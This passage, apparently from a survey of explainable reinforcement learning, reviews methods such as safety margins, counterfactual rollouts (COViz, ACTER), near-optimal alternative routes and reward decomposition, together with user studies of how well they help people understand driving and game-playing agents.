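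These simulations are too slow to run while the agent is acting. Grushin and colleagues needed about a week of computing for two agents in each of two Atari games. They therefore ran the simulations in advance and related the results to a score that is quick to compute. The score was the best Q-value minus the worst or, for an agent with a policy network, the largest log probability minus the smallest. For each agent, they took one moment from each of 1,000 games, choosing half at random and half to cover the whole range of the score. They then measured the loss from up to 32 random actions.

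The resulting table gives, with 95% confidence, the number of random actions the agent can take before the loss might exceed a chosen limit. They call this number the safety margin. Unlike the action gap, it is measured in actions, so a supervisor can understand it without knowing the scale of the Q-values. On held-out moments, the loss stayed within the 95% bounds between 93% and 100% of the time, depending on the agent, the game and the number of actions.

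In Beamrider, a shooting game, an A3C agent had an average safety margin of 9.2 actions when the limit was a loss of 1 in discounted reward. One step before the agent lost its ship, the average was 2.5. The quick score was in its top 5% just before 47% of these losses. Grushin and colleagues infer that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent about half of the agent's errors. This is optimistic, because no human supervisor took part and a warning one step ahead leaves a fraction of a second to find a better action. For APE-X, an agent based on DQN, the score was in its top 5% before only 22% of losses, so most losses came without such a warning.

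True criticality also fails in the ladder example. Keeping the lane is actually worth −40, while a random action is worth −6.9 on average, so the true criticality for one action is −33.1. A random action would be better than the car's choice, so by this measure mistakes at that moment do no harm. Grushin and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that departing from the agent's policy does little harm when the policy is about to destroy the agent.

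They argue that the quick score is typically high at such moments anyway, because the network has learned from similar scenes in which it acted better. This should help with a familiar danger that the agent handles badly, but not with the ladder, whose quick score is 0.5. The 95% confidence level allows for some moments with a low score and a high cost, but only if moments of that kind occurred in the sampled games.

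### Dangers that drop out during training

An agent can also lose the large margins it once had. *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the variance of the Q-values across actions while DQN agents were trained. For the car's lane choice, this variance is about 7.7. The first task was a maze with a narrow gap between two cliffs, where a wrong move ended the attempt. Some agents reduced their random exploration on a fixed schedule, and others reduced it only when their average reward improved.

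Both kinds of agent ended up with similar rewards, and both entered the gap about 6,000 times during training. But in the researchers' example of an agent on the fixed schedule, the gap stood out as critical early in training and later faded, while with adaptive exploration it continued to stand out. The researchers then trained agents to drive on a simulated motorway and tested them in four dangerous scenes. On the fixed schedule, the variance rose until about episode 1,000 and then fell in all four scenes, even as the rewards kept improving. With adaptive exploration, it fell in only one scene.

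The researchers hypothesize that the difference comes from the variety of the agents' experience. Declining exploration may contribute, because an agent that takes bad actions less often has fewer chances to correct its estimates of them. Best minus worst, best minus mean and the variance all depend on those estimates. The researchers also point out that a high variance may reflect uncertain estimates rather than real danger, so a falling variance might mean that the estimates have become more certain. Whatever the cause, two cars that drive equally well could produce different highlights, and a car's highlights could leave out a danger that they included a month earlier.

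### Choosing scenes without the agent's margins

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, choose scenes by how well they let someone predict the agent's actions. They train a simple classifier on the states and actions in a candidate summary and test how well it predicts the agent's actions elsewhere. They then search for the summary that gives the best predictions.

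The user study used a simulated car with a deliberate flaw. It drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only ever accelerated or only ever braked. The 160 participants watched a five-episode summary with either a high or a low score, then chose in which of two paused scenes they would take over. Those who had watched a high-scoring summary did better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to identify the leftmost lane. The study did not include HIGHLIGHTS, so it doesn't show that this selection method is better than one based on margins. An earlier pilot found a problem that could affect both methods. When a summary contained collisions, people tended to associate the agent with other collisions and overlook its speed and lane changes. Best minus worst is likely to favour scenes close to a collision, so its summaries may also lead people to overlook other behaviour.

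This method still draws on recordings of the agent's past behaviour, and a ladder may never appear in them. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), Frost, Watkins and colleagues instead start the agent in states found by a separate exploration policy. These states are meant to cover everything the agent could reach. Their user study compared this approach with random states and with the ten states of lowest entropy, and tested how well each prepared people for an agent that starts from unfamiliar situations. They expected the low-entropy states to be uninformative about such situations.

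Another option is to score the agent's behaviour with an outside measure. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had participants correct an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava in a small grid world. The system then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with the corrections, and the new policy was sometimes worse. One group saw no demonstration of the change. The others saw the old and new policies side by side on the same board as before, on a random board or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. These scores were calculated from the rules of the game, not from either policy's estimates.

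People who saw the board with the largest difference were significantly better at telling whether the update had helped or harmed the agent, and less likely to assume that their feedback had improved it. The same approach could expose the ladder problem if one version of the car avoided ladders and another hit them. But somebody would have to anticipate the problem, because the simulator would need to include ladders and the scoring rule would need to penalise hitting them.

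## Showing what the alternative would have led to

Viewers of HIGHLIGHTS clips have to imagine the alternative, but a simulator can show it. In a counterfactual rollout, the simulator makes the agent take the foil and then lets it follow its own policy again. The passenger could watch the car move left and drive on for a few seconds, instead of hearing that moving left scored 9.8.

### COViz

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, present an algorithm called COViz that produces such rollouts. The foil is normally the agent's second-best action, which they assume is the most relevant alternative, but the algorithm can also use the worst action or one that the user names. At every step of a simulated drive, COViz does the following:

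1. It saves the current state.
2. It forces the agent to take the second-best action, lets it follow its policy from there, and records the next k states.
3. It restores the saved state, and the agent takes its preferred action and drives on.

After the drive, COViz pairs each rollout with what the agent actually did over the same k steps. One video shows both, with a red rectangle representing the counterfactual car. The rectangle starts around the real car and moves away from it if the two runs diverge.

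Amitai and colleagues set k, the number of extra steps simulated for each decision, to 7. With fewer steps, the consequences of the second-best action might not have time to appear, while with more, the outcome would depend increasingly on later events. An hour's drive at one decision per second requires 25,200 extra steps, but the method can simulate them in advance.

Nobody could watch a pair of runs for every decision, so COViz ranks the pairs by how much the last states of the two runs differ in value:

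importance = | V(last state after the preferred action) − V(last state after the foil) |

V is the agent's estimate of the return it can expect from a state. If the real run ends on a clear road with a value of 10 and the counterfactual run ends behind a slow lorry with a value of 7, the importance is 3. For their studies, Amitai and colleagues simulated 200 drives per agent and used the four highest-ranking pairs, leaving out pairs that overlapped too much.

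The paired video and the ranking both come from DISAGREEMENTS, an earlier algorithm for comparing two agents, introduced in *I Don't Think So*. One agent acts, and at every step the algorithm checks what the other would do. When their choices differ, the other agent takes over for a few steps (five in the video game Frogger, ten on a simulated highway). The algorithm then returns to the state where they disagreed, and the first agent continues. Later the agents swap roles. In a study with 74 participants, people who watched DISAGREEMENTS videos were significantly better at picking the stronger of two Frogger agents than people who watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each.

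COViz adapts this approach to a single agent, so the same agent controls both runs. After taking its second-ranked action in one of them, it may reverse that action at the first opportunity. In DISAGREEMENTS, the agent that takes over ranks the new action first, so it will often continue in the same direction.

### What people learned from the paired runs

Amitai and colleagues tested COViz with three agents that drove on a simulated highway. All three lost 3 points for a collision, but they earned different amounts for changing lanes, driving fast and using the rightmost lane. One agent, for example, earned 8 for the rightmost lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. Participants watched four scenes of each agent and then judged which of two rewards, such as those for speed and changing lanes, carried more weight for that agent.

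In the first study, each participant saw only one type of explanation. One group saw COViz videos, and another saw reward bars, which split an action's Q-value into the parts that come from each reward. A third group saw both, and a control group saw plain clips of the same agents. In the second study, each participant used all three types of explanation, one per agent. The table gives the average share of correct answers:

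| | Study 1 (115 participants) | Study 2 (49 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain clips | 0.31 | not included |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, COViz and reward bars together were significantly better than either explanation alone (p < 0.001), while the two alone did not differ significantly. In the first study, the combination helped most with the agent that earned 8 for the rightmost lane and 3 for changing lanes. These two preferences are hard to tell apart on video because a car that keeps returning to the rightmost lane also keeps changing lanes.

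Participants did not do well with COViz on its own, scoring 0.42. Amitai and colleagues describe this as better than random, but guessing between two rewards should be right half the time. The score would be above chance only if participants had further options, such as saying that both rewards mattered equally. Even with the combination, participants got more than a third of the answers wrong.

Participants' opinions did not match their results. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first, and 26 ranked the combination last. One of them called it "too confusing". Participants always saw the combination last in that study, so tiredness may have lowered its ranking and practice may have raised its score. Practice can't explain the combination's score in the first study, which was just as good, because nobody there saw more than one type of explanation. The control group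 in the first study gave the highest satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, and had the fewest correct answers, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

The choice of scenes also affected the results. Amitai and colleagues repeated the main study with scenes sampled according to how often the agent encountered them. All the explanations helped about equally when these scenes happened to be informative, but only the combination did better than chance when they were not.

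### When the agent undoes the alternative

Amitai and colleagues also tried choosing scenes by the difference in Q-values between the preferred action and another action, as HIGHLIGHTS does. This didn't work, because the two runs in each pair were almost identical. The agent took the forced action and then went straight back to its original path. It had the strongest incentive to go back in the scenes with the largest Q-value differences.

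The Q-value of the foil already includes this return trip, so very different alternatives can have the same action gap. Suppose the car makes one decision per second, has a discount factor of 0.9 and earns 1 for every second of driving. Keeping its lane is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.0. At least two reward rules would make moving left worth 9.8.

The designers might deduct 0.2 for every second in the left lane. A car forced to move left then loses 0.2 and returns a second later. Or they might deduct 0.2 for every lane change and treat the lanes as equally good. The car again loses 0.2 by moving left, but it stays there because it would lose another 0.2 by returning.

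| | 0.2 per second in the left lane | 0.2 per lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Action gap | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lane after seven seconds | original | left |
| Difference in value between the last states | 0 | 0 |
| Loss if the car must stay left for three seconds | 0.54 | 0.2 |
| Loss if the car must stay left for seven seconds | 1.04 | 0.2 |
| Loss if the car must stay left for good | 2.0 | 0.2 |

A small gap between two actions' values may mean that the agent can undo the alternative with little loss of reward, not that the two options are alike. Suppose the estimated value is 10.0 for a car staying in its lane and 9.8 for moving to the left lane. If the reward function makes a deduction for every second spent in the left lane, a passenger would be wrong to conclude that the left lane is nearly as good as the car's own. If it instead makes a deduction for every lane change, she would be right, apart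 from the deduction for moving there. A seven-second video of what follows the move would help her distinguish the two cases, because the car returns to its lane in the first and stays left in the second.

But COViz would probably not show her either video, because the last states have equal values under both rules, which gives both pairs an importance of 0. This is reasonable when the runs rejoin, but it also hides a real alternative that is just as good. The ranking also ignores any reward lost before the last state. If the car braked sharply and returned to its normal speed within seven seconds, the importance would be close to 0 however unpleasant the braking was.

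How easily an agent can undo an action depends on the task and the time step. A car can usually return to its lane, but if it misses its exit, it faces a long detour. At ten decisions a second, the car would hardly begin to leave its lane before correcting itself.

Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a whole sequence of alternative actions instead of one. In the example, this shows a difference that can't be seen in the action gap, because the loss grows with time under one rule but not the other. But each additional forced action takes the run further from what the agent would do by itself, which makes it harder to treat the result as a causal account of the agent's choice.

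### Changing several actions

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) looks for alternative action sequences after a failure. In its highway task, it takes the last five actions before a crash and searches for a changed version that would have avoided the crash in the same traffic. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate sequences. The algorithm favours sequences that change few actions, change them late, and still work when the other vehicles behave differently.

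The agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 drives, and ACTER found a way to avoid 89% of the crashes. Five simpler methods, which each picked a single action, for example the one with the highest HIGHLIGHTS score, and tried random replacements for it, avoided between 15% and 53%. The gap was smaller in a second task, growing a tomato plant, where changing the single action that HIGHLIGHTS picked saved the plant in 92% of cases, against 100% for ACTER. The plant often died because the agent hadn't harvested it in time, and harvesting earlier is a single action that the agent can't undo.

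This fits the idea that one change is often too little when later actions can cancel it out. But it is not strong evidence, because ACTER also had more freedom to choose which action to change. Its highway solutions changed an average of one and a half of the five actions (30%). Since every solution changed at least one action, at least about half must have changed only one. Part of ACTER's advantage therefore came from finding the right moment to change an action.

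Gajcin and Dusparic found that suggesting a replacement action did little to help people diagnose or avoid an agent's crashes. They showed 60 participants examples of crashes, telling half of them which action to change and what to replace it with, and the other half only which action to change. In new crashes shown without explanations, the two groups were about equally likely to identify the responsible action (43% and 42%) and to find a way to avoid the crash (17% and 18.5%). The group that had seen the replacements nevertheless reported significantly more confidence in their understanding of the agent (p = 0.034).

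### Small changes to continuous actions

COViz has no runner-up to force when the action is continuous, such as a steering angle or an insulin dose. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) instead look for a sequence of actions that stays close to what the agent did but earns more reward. Their foil improves on the agent's choices, whereas a runner-up is an action the agent considered worse. Their method can therefore show an engineer what the agent should have done differently, but it doesn't explain to a passenger why the agent rejected an alternative.

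They measure the distance between the original actions a and the new actions a′ by adding up the relative changes:

D = Σ |a − a′| / (|a| + δ)

The small positive number δ prevents division by zero. In the main example, an agent gives a simulated diabetes patient a dose of insulin every three minutes and earns reward for keeping blood glucose in a healthy range. Over one hour, the agent earned a reward of 12.8. An alternative series of doses, at a distance of 1.13 from the agent's own, would have earned 13.7. Spread over 20 doses, that distance is an average change of slightly under 6% per dose.

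To find such alternatives, Dong and colleagues train a new policy with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions. The policy starts from the same state as the recorded run and learns to maximise its total reward minus λD, where λ sets the weight of deviations. It receives the penalty only at the end of each run. In the AIhub article *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), Dong acknowledges that this may give the policy too little feedback in long tasks or tasks that require fine control.

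On a simulated lunar lander, the method found a better alternative for 81% of the 20-step test runs. But running the original agent again from the same starting point beat the recorded run in 61% of cases, so many of those runs were easy to improve on. Compared with these reruns, the new policy's extra reward outweighed its extra deviation in only 38% of cases. When Dong and colleagues trained on several strengths of gravity, this share rose to 94%.

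The distance measure would need adjusting for a car because it uses relative changes, so even a small deviation from an action near zero counts as very large. With δ = 0.01, steering at 11° instead of 10° gives a distance of about 0.1, while steering at 1° instead of 0° gives 100. A car that is driving straight would have almost no alternatives close enough to be chosen.

Dong and colleagues also tested a variant in which the policy had to follow a fixed rule in some states. Giving a standard insulin dose whenever glucose was low worked well, but switching off the lander's engines whenever it was moving slowly sideways did not work well, and the share of runs with a better alternative fell to 31%. They attribute the difference to how long the effects of actions last. Engine thrust changes the lander's speed immediately and its effect soon fades, while insulin acts slowly and keeps working.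 A seven-step rollout of a single changed dose would cover only 21 minutes, which may be too short for the dose's effects to appear.

### Alternative routes

Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *What are my options?*, deal with reversible deviations by training a separate policy for each alternative. Their method, Diverse Near-Optimal Alternatives, looks for routes that differ in shape but earn nearly as much as the best one. An alternative counts as near-optimal if its value from the starting state is at least a fraction ε of the optimal value:

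V(alternative) / V(optimal) ≥ ε

With ε = 0.99, the car's alternatives must be worth at least 9.9, so moving left once, which is worth 9.8, doesn't qualify. It does qualify if ε is lowered to 0.90.

The method divides the space into square cells and joins neighbouring cells into a corridor that leads away from the starting point. One edge of the last cell serves as the exit. For each corridor, Q-learning then solves a local problem with modified rewards:

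- Inside the corridor, the agent earns the usual rewards.
- If it leaves the corridor anywhere but at the exit, the run ends and it earns nothing more.
- If it reaches the exit, the run ends and it receives the optimal value of the state it has reached, as if it followed the optimal policy from then on.

An agent following the resulting local policy has a reason to stay on the alternative route, unlike the agent in COViz. In the complete alternative, the agent follows this local policy until it reaches the exit or strays from the corridor, then switches to the original optimal policy.

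Brindise and colleagues prove that the complete alternative is worth at least its value in the local problem. The local problem assigns no value to leaving the corridor, but an agent that left would continue with its original policy and could still earn reward. So if the local value is at least ε times the optimal value, the alternative is certain to qualify. If the local value is lower, the method drops every longer corridor that begins the same way. This avoids a lot of computation, because each additional cell otherwise multiplies the number of possible corridors by about four on a flat grid.

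This test gives different results for the alternatives under the two reward rules, even though their action gaps were the same. Suppose the corridor is the left lane for the next seven seconds. If the car loses 0.2 for every second there, the route is worth 8.96, which is just under 90% of 10.0, so it fails with ε = 0.90. If the car loses 0.2 only for changing lanes, the route is worth 9.8 and passes.

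The guarantee takes the optimal values as given, so it can't correct a network that undervalues a danger. It also requires non-negative rewards, while a driving agent normally receives a large penalty for a collision. Designers could add a constant to every reward, but this changes which alternatives qualify. Adding 10 per step, for example, raises the value of braking from 40% to 94.5% of the best action's value (104 against 110 for keeping the lane), so braking qualifies with ε = 0.90.

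A high expected value doesn't guarantee that the agent will usually stay on the route, since a few very successful runs could make up for many failures. Brindise and colleagues therefore also derive a minimum for the probability of reaching the exit:

P(success) ≥ [V(local) − r / (1 − γ)] / (γ^τ × V(exit))

Here r is the largest reward for a single step inside the corridor, V(exit) is the highest optimal value at the exit, and the agent needs at least τ steps to get there. Suppose the corridor contains no rewards, arriving is worth at most 0.8 at the start, after discounting, and the route is worth 0.4. Then at least half of the runs must arrive, because the others earn nothing. But for a car that earns 1 every second, r / (1 − γ) is already 10, which is as much as any route could be worth, so the bound doesn't guarantee that any runs arrive.

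Brindise and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a standard task in which an agent must cross a slippery, icy grid without falling into holes. In their 10 × 10 version, each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and slips to each side with probability 0.05. The agent earns a reward only at the goal. Their highlighted results for five-cell corridors include one option with ε = 0.99 and another with ε = 0.90. In 500 test runs, the agent reached the exit of the first corridor 48.6% of the time, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 34.1%, and the exit of the second 72.6% of the time, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 26.2%.

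The researchers compared their method with Quality Diversity, a family of methods that search for many good solutions with different behaviours. The better of the two Quality Diversity algorithms they tried reached the exit of the second corridor in 38.2% of runs, and neither found a reliable policy for the first. Their own method's success rates of 48.6% and 72.6% are also low for an explanation. If a user picks the first option because of its route, the agent will fail to follow that route about half the time. Brindise and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and did not test it with users.

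### Best, likeliest and worst cases

When chance plays a large part, one simulated run per action can mislead, because a viewer who sees the car move left without trouble may have seen a lucky run. In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay show three runs from the same state. The agent follows its policy in all three, but the environment's responses are the worst possible for the agent in one, the best possible in another and the most likely in the third.

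They prove that finding the exact runs is W[1]-hard in the number of steps, so the search is likely to become unmanageable as the runs get longer. Their method, SXp, approximates the runs by treating the environment as a second learning agent. In Frozen Lake, the second agent decides which way the first slips. A hostile environment is rewarded when the agent falls into a hole, and a favourable one when it reaches the goal. For the likeliest run, SXp picks the most probable outcome at each step.

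To check the approximations, Saulières and colleagues generated 10,000 random runs from each starting state and calculated what share were no worse than the hostile run and what share were no better than the favourable one. On a 4 × 4 lake, both figures were 100% for all seven starting states. On an 8 × 8 lake, they averaged 83% and 82%, and the lower figures came from areas the agent had rarely visited in training. In a task with four drones in gusty wind, the averages were 94% and 92%.

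The hostile environment can also test the policy. Saulières and colleagues designed a 7 × 7 lake that a careful agent could cross without risk of falling in. After the agent learned to do this, the hostile environment learned nothing, because it could never make the agent fall.

SXp follows only the actions that the agent chooses, but an explanation could show the three runs twice, once after keeping the lane and once after moving left. The passenger could then see that one of two options with similar values is riskier. No user study has tested SXp, and its labels can mislead. In the version of Frozen Lake that Saulières and colleagues used, the agent moves in the intended direction or slips to either side with equal probability. A five-step run labelled the likeliest therefore typically has a probability of only about 0.4%, the same as many other runs.

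The worst case can be rarer still. In the drone task, the wind blows left with probability 0.1, so a hostile run that required six such gusts in a row would occur once in a million attempts. The exact definition of a worst case lets users exclude events that are much less likely than the most likely one, but the learned hostile environment can set the wind to any direction at every step. A passenger shown a worst-case crash after moving left would also need to know how likely that crash was.

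## Breaking the difference in value into reasons

Videos of the two runs show the passenger what each action would lead to, but she still has to guess which differences decided the choice. If the car's reward is a sum of named parts, such as speed and safety, the designers can show her by splitting the 0.2 advantage of keeping the lane over moving left into the same parts.

### Reward decomposition

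Researchers had already split rewards into parts to speed up learning when Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used the idea to explain decisions. The designers define a set of reward types, and at every step the environment returns a separate reward for each type. For each type c, the network learns a Q-value that counts only rewards of that type. The parts of the reward add up to the whole reward, so the partial Q-values add up to the ordinary one:

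R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent still takes the action with the highest total. To explain why it preferred a₁ to a₂, the method subtracts one action's values from the other's, type by type:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

These differences add up to the difference between the two Q-values, which is the action gap if a₂ is the runner-up. Suppose the car earns reward for speed and loses it for collisions (safety) and abrupt manoeuvres (smoothness):

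| | Keep lane | Move left | Brake | Keep lane minus move left | Keep lane minus brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| Safety | −1.0 | −2.5 | −2.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Smoothness | −1.0 | −1.7 | −2.0 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.8 | 4.0 | +0.2 | +6.0 |

The passenger now has a reason as well as a foil. The car estimated that moving left would be faster, but riskier and less smooth. If she asks about braking instead, the answer is mostly about speed.

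### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

Three parts are easy to read, but OpenAI's reward for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2 has more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of the chosen action add up to

d = Σ |Δ_c| over the types with Δ_c < 0

and the explanation is the smallest set M of types for which

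Σ Δ_c > d, summing over the types in M

To find this set, the method adds advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds d. For keeping the lane rather than moving left, d is 2.0. Safety contributes only 1.5, and adding smoothness brings the sum to 2.2, so the set contains both.

A second set shows why the first can't be smaller. Without its smallest member, the first set is worth 2.2 − 0.7 = 1.5, and the second set contains the fewest disadvantages that add up to more than this. Here it contains only speed, at 2.0. The passenger could be told that safety and smoothness together outweighed speed, and that neither would have done so alone.

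This explanation is no shorter than the full list. If the safety advantage were 5.0, safety alone would be enough and the explanation could omit smoothness. When the chosen action is better in every part, as when keeping the lane is compared with braking, there are no disadvantages to outweigh, and Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty.

The method tends to shorten the explanation least when the best and second-best actions are nearly tied. The total advantages exceed the total disadvantages by exactly the action gap, so the explanation can only leave out advantages that add up to less than the gap. If the gap is 0.2, for example, an advantage of 0.3 has to stay in.

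### Indifference and conflict

A lead of 0.2 could also come from differences of −0.1 for speed, +0.2 for safety and +0.1 for smoothness. The two actions would then be nearly alike in everything the reward covers, and the car would be close to indifferent between them. With the original differences of −2.0, +1.5 and +0.7, the actions differ greatly, but their large advantages and disadvantages almost cancel. Ignoring the signs, the differences add up to 0.4 in the first case and 4.2 in the second. No margin calculated from the total Q-values can distinguish indifference from conflict.

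The distinction between indifference and conflict matters to the passenger. If the two actions were about equal on every count, she has little reason to object to either. If each was better on some counts, she might reasonably disagree with the car's choice, because someone late for a flight may care more about speed than the designers did.

It also matters to the designers. In the conflict, if they make speed count 10% more, its difference becomes −2.2 and the two actions tie, so any larger increase makes moving left the better action. In the case of indifference, they would have to triple the weight of speed to produce a tie. Both calculations assume that the car drives the same way afterwards, but retraining it with the new weights could change how it drives.

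Whether a conflict is visible depends on how the designers split the reward. If they merge speed and safety into one "progress" part, its difference is −0.5, compared with +0.7 for smoothness, and the conflict looks much milder. A conflict can also disappear within a single part. If the left lane is faster for ten seconds and then slower, the gain and the loss may cancel, leaving a speed difference near zero. Juozapaitis and colleagues treat splitting rewards by time as a separate, complementary technique.

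### Which future the parts describe

A partial Q-value is a forecast, so its meaning depends on how the training algorithm assumes the agent will act later. The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) trains each partial Q-value as if the agent will later maximise that part of the reward alone. Suppose the car can next overtake, with a speed value of 10 and a safety value of −6, or hang back, with values of 4 and −1. The totals are 4 and 3, so the car will overtake and the state is worth 4. HRA instead adds the best speed value, 10, to the best safety value, −1, and gets 9, which neither action can achieve.

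Juozapaitis and colleagues show the consequences in a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. An HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. It did this because the part of its value for gold predicted that it could still collect some gold before taking the treasure, which would end the game, and the part for treasure predicted that it would get the treasure as well.

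SARSA, another training algorithm, learns the values of the policy the agent follows during training, including its random exploratory actions. If the agent stops exploring after training, its partial values still include losses from random mistakes that it no longer makes.

Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore use a third algorithm, which first finds the next action a⁺ with the highest total value and then updates every part on the assumption that the agent will take it:

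Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) ]

They prove that each part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy when the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. The proof does not cover neural networks, although their network version came close to the correct values in the grid world.

The parts also helped the researchers find two faults that a single Q-value would have hidden, in agents that played a lunar-lander game. The game's designers had added "shaping" rewards for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad, to guide learning. One agent landed reliably, but even near the ground its choices depended mostly on these rewards and hardly at all on the crash penalty. An HRA agent had large positive values for a speed penalty that could never be positive, and the researchers traced this error to the optimiser,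 the procedure that adjusts the network's weights.

### Explaining by predicted events

"Safety +1.5" is still abstract, and a passenger may prefer to hear what would happen. Of the works Saulières surveys that give explanations by expected outcomes, 16 describe future states and 10 describe rewards.

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that lets the user ask about a whole course of action, such as going right until there is a wall and then up. The method adds a bonus to the agent's Q-values for the actions in the question, which produces a foil policy. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the simulated agent gradually returns to its own policy. The method simulates both policies, and classifiers translate the results into named events, such as entering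 a forest or falling into a trap. The explanation lists the events that occur under one policy and not the other. For the car, the explanation might be that moving left would take it past a lorry but put a faster car close behind it.

In its basic form, the method follows the most probable outcome at every step, so it can miss unlikely events. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100 points and moving left raises the probability of a collision by 1.5 percentage points. That added risk accounts for the whole safety difference of 1.5 points, but the most probable run contains no collision. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that one could build a model of many possible outcomes instead.

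The researchers asked 82 people to choose between pairs of example explanations for a simple grid world. Participants preferred explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The researchers caution that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple world. The survey also didn't test what participants understood from the explanations.

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, object that these simulated events play no part in how the agent forms its preferences. In their own design, the agent learns to predict features of its future that people can understand, such as how much fuel it will use, and has to calculate its Q-values from those predictions:

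Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), …, Fₙ(s, a))

Each F is the expected discounted total of one feature, and C is a learned function that combines them. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the parts of the reward and C adds up the Fs.

When C is more complicated, Lin and colleagues use a technique called integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from the runner-up's predictions to those of the chosen action, and averages how strongly the Q-value responds to each prediction along the way. These averages serve as weights w, and the weighted differences add up to the gap:

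Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂) = Σ wᵢ [Fᵢ(s, a₁) − Fᵢ(s, a₂)]

Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if it satisfies this equation, but several explanations can do so. Suppose the Q-value is the product of two predictions that both rise from 0 to 1. Raising them together along the straight line gives each half the credit, while raising one before the other gives the second all of it. The sum is the same in both cases. An explanation can also be sound when the predictions are inaccurate.

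In a lunar-lander example, the agent valued firing the main engine only slightly more than firing the right engine. According to the explanation, the difference came from the distance to the landing pad and the landing of the right leg, a preference that Lin and colleagues consider somewhat arbitrary. Other examples exposed mistakes. In one, an agent balancing a pole on a cart moved left even when it was about to run off that end of the track, and the explanation showed that it did so because of the pole's angle. The agent had not learned how much the left edge mattered, presumably because it had rarely been there in training. Lin and colleagues did not test whether other people could find such mistakes.

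### What people learned from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no background in AI. Participants watched an agent play a game and, for each of 14 decisions, predicted which of four areas it would attack before seeing what it did. One group saw reward bars for each action. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the partial Q-values. A third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

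People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone led to a significant improvement. When the researchers pooled the groups, reward bars had a significant benefit (p = 0.012) and saliency maps had a weaker one (p = 0.086).

Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent predicted large penalties for harming its allies even when it attacked enemies. The researchers had trained the agent with SARSA, so its values still reflected random attacks on allies during training. These participants knew nothing about SARSA but had spotted the kind of error that Juozapaitis and colleagues warn about.

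The explanations did not significantly improve predictions. In three of the decisions, people given both explanations were the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. The group given both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, and some of its members complained that there was too much to take in.

The groups may not have differed because the scoring treated all wrong answers alike, even when a participant had picked the runner-up. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) rescored each prediction by how far the predicted action's Q-value fell below that of the agent's actual choice. In the first decision, the four Q-values were 31, −28, −284 and −313, so predicting the runner-up counted as an error of 59 points and predicting the worst action as an error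 of 344. The groups still did not differ significantly (p = 0.87).

Koujalgi and colleagues also had 86 people predict moves on a board with 36 squares. Some saw the agent's scores for all the squares, ranked from best to worst. This ranking evidently did not help people much. The only significant difference was that people who saw it together with a chart of scores on each square made worse predictions for the first move (p = 0.042).

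Reward bars did better in a study that asked about the agent's priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 127 people who judged highway-driving agents and 159 who judged Pac-Man agents. Participants saw scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars. They said which of two rewards an agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent between them, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

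The bars significantly improved the answers in both games, whichever way the scenes were chosen (p < 0.02 on the highway and p < 0.001 in Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS scenes helped significantly only in Pac-Man and only without bars. One driving agent earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, preferences that are fairly close. The shares of correct answers about this agent were:

| | Random scenes | HIGHLIGHTS scenes |
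|---|---|---|
| Without reward bars | 18% | 26% |
| With reward bars | 44% | 55% |

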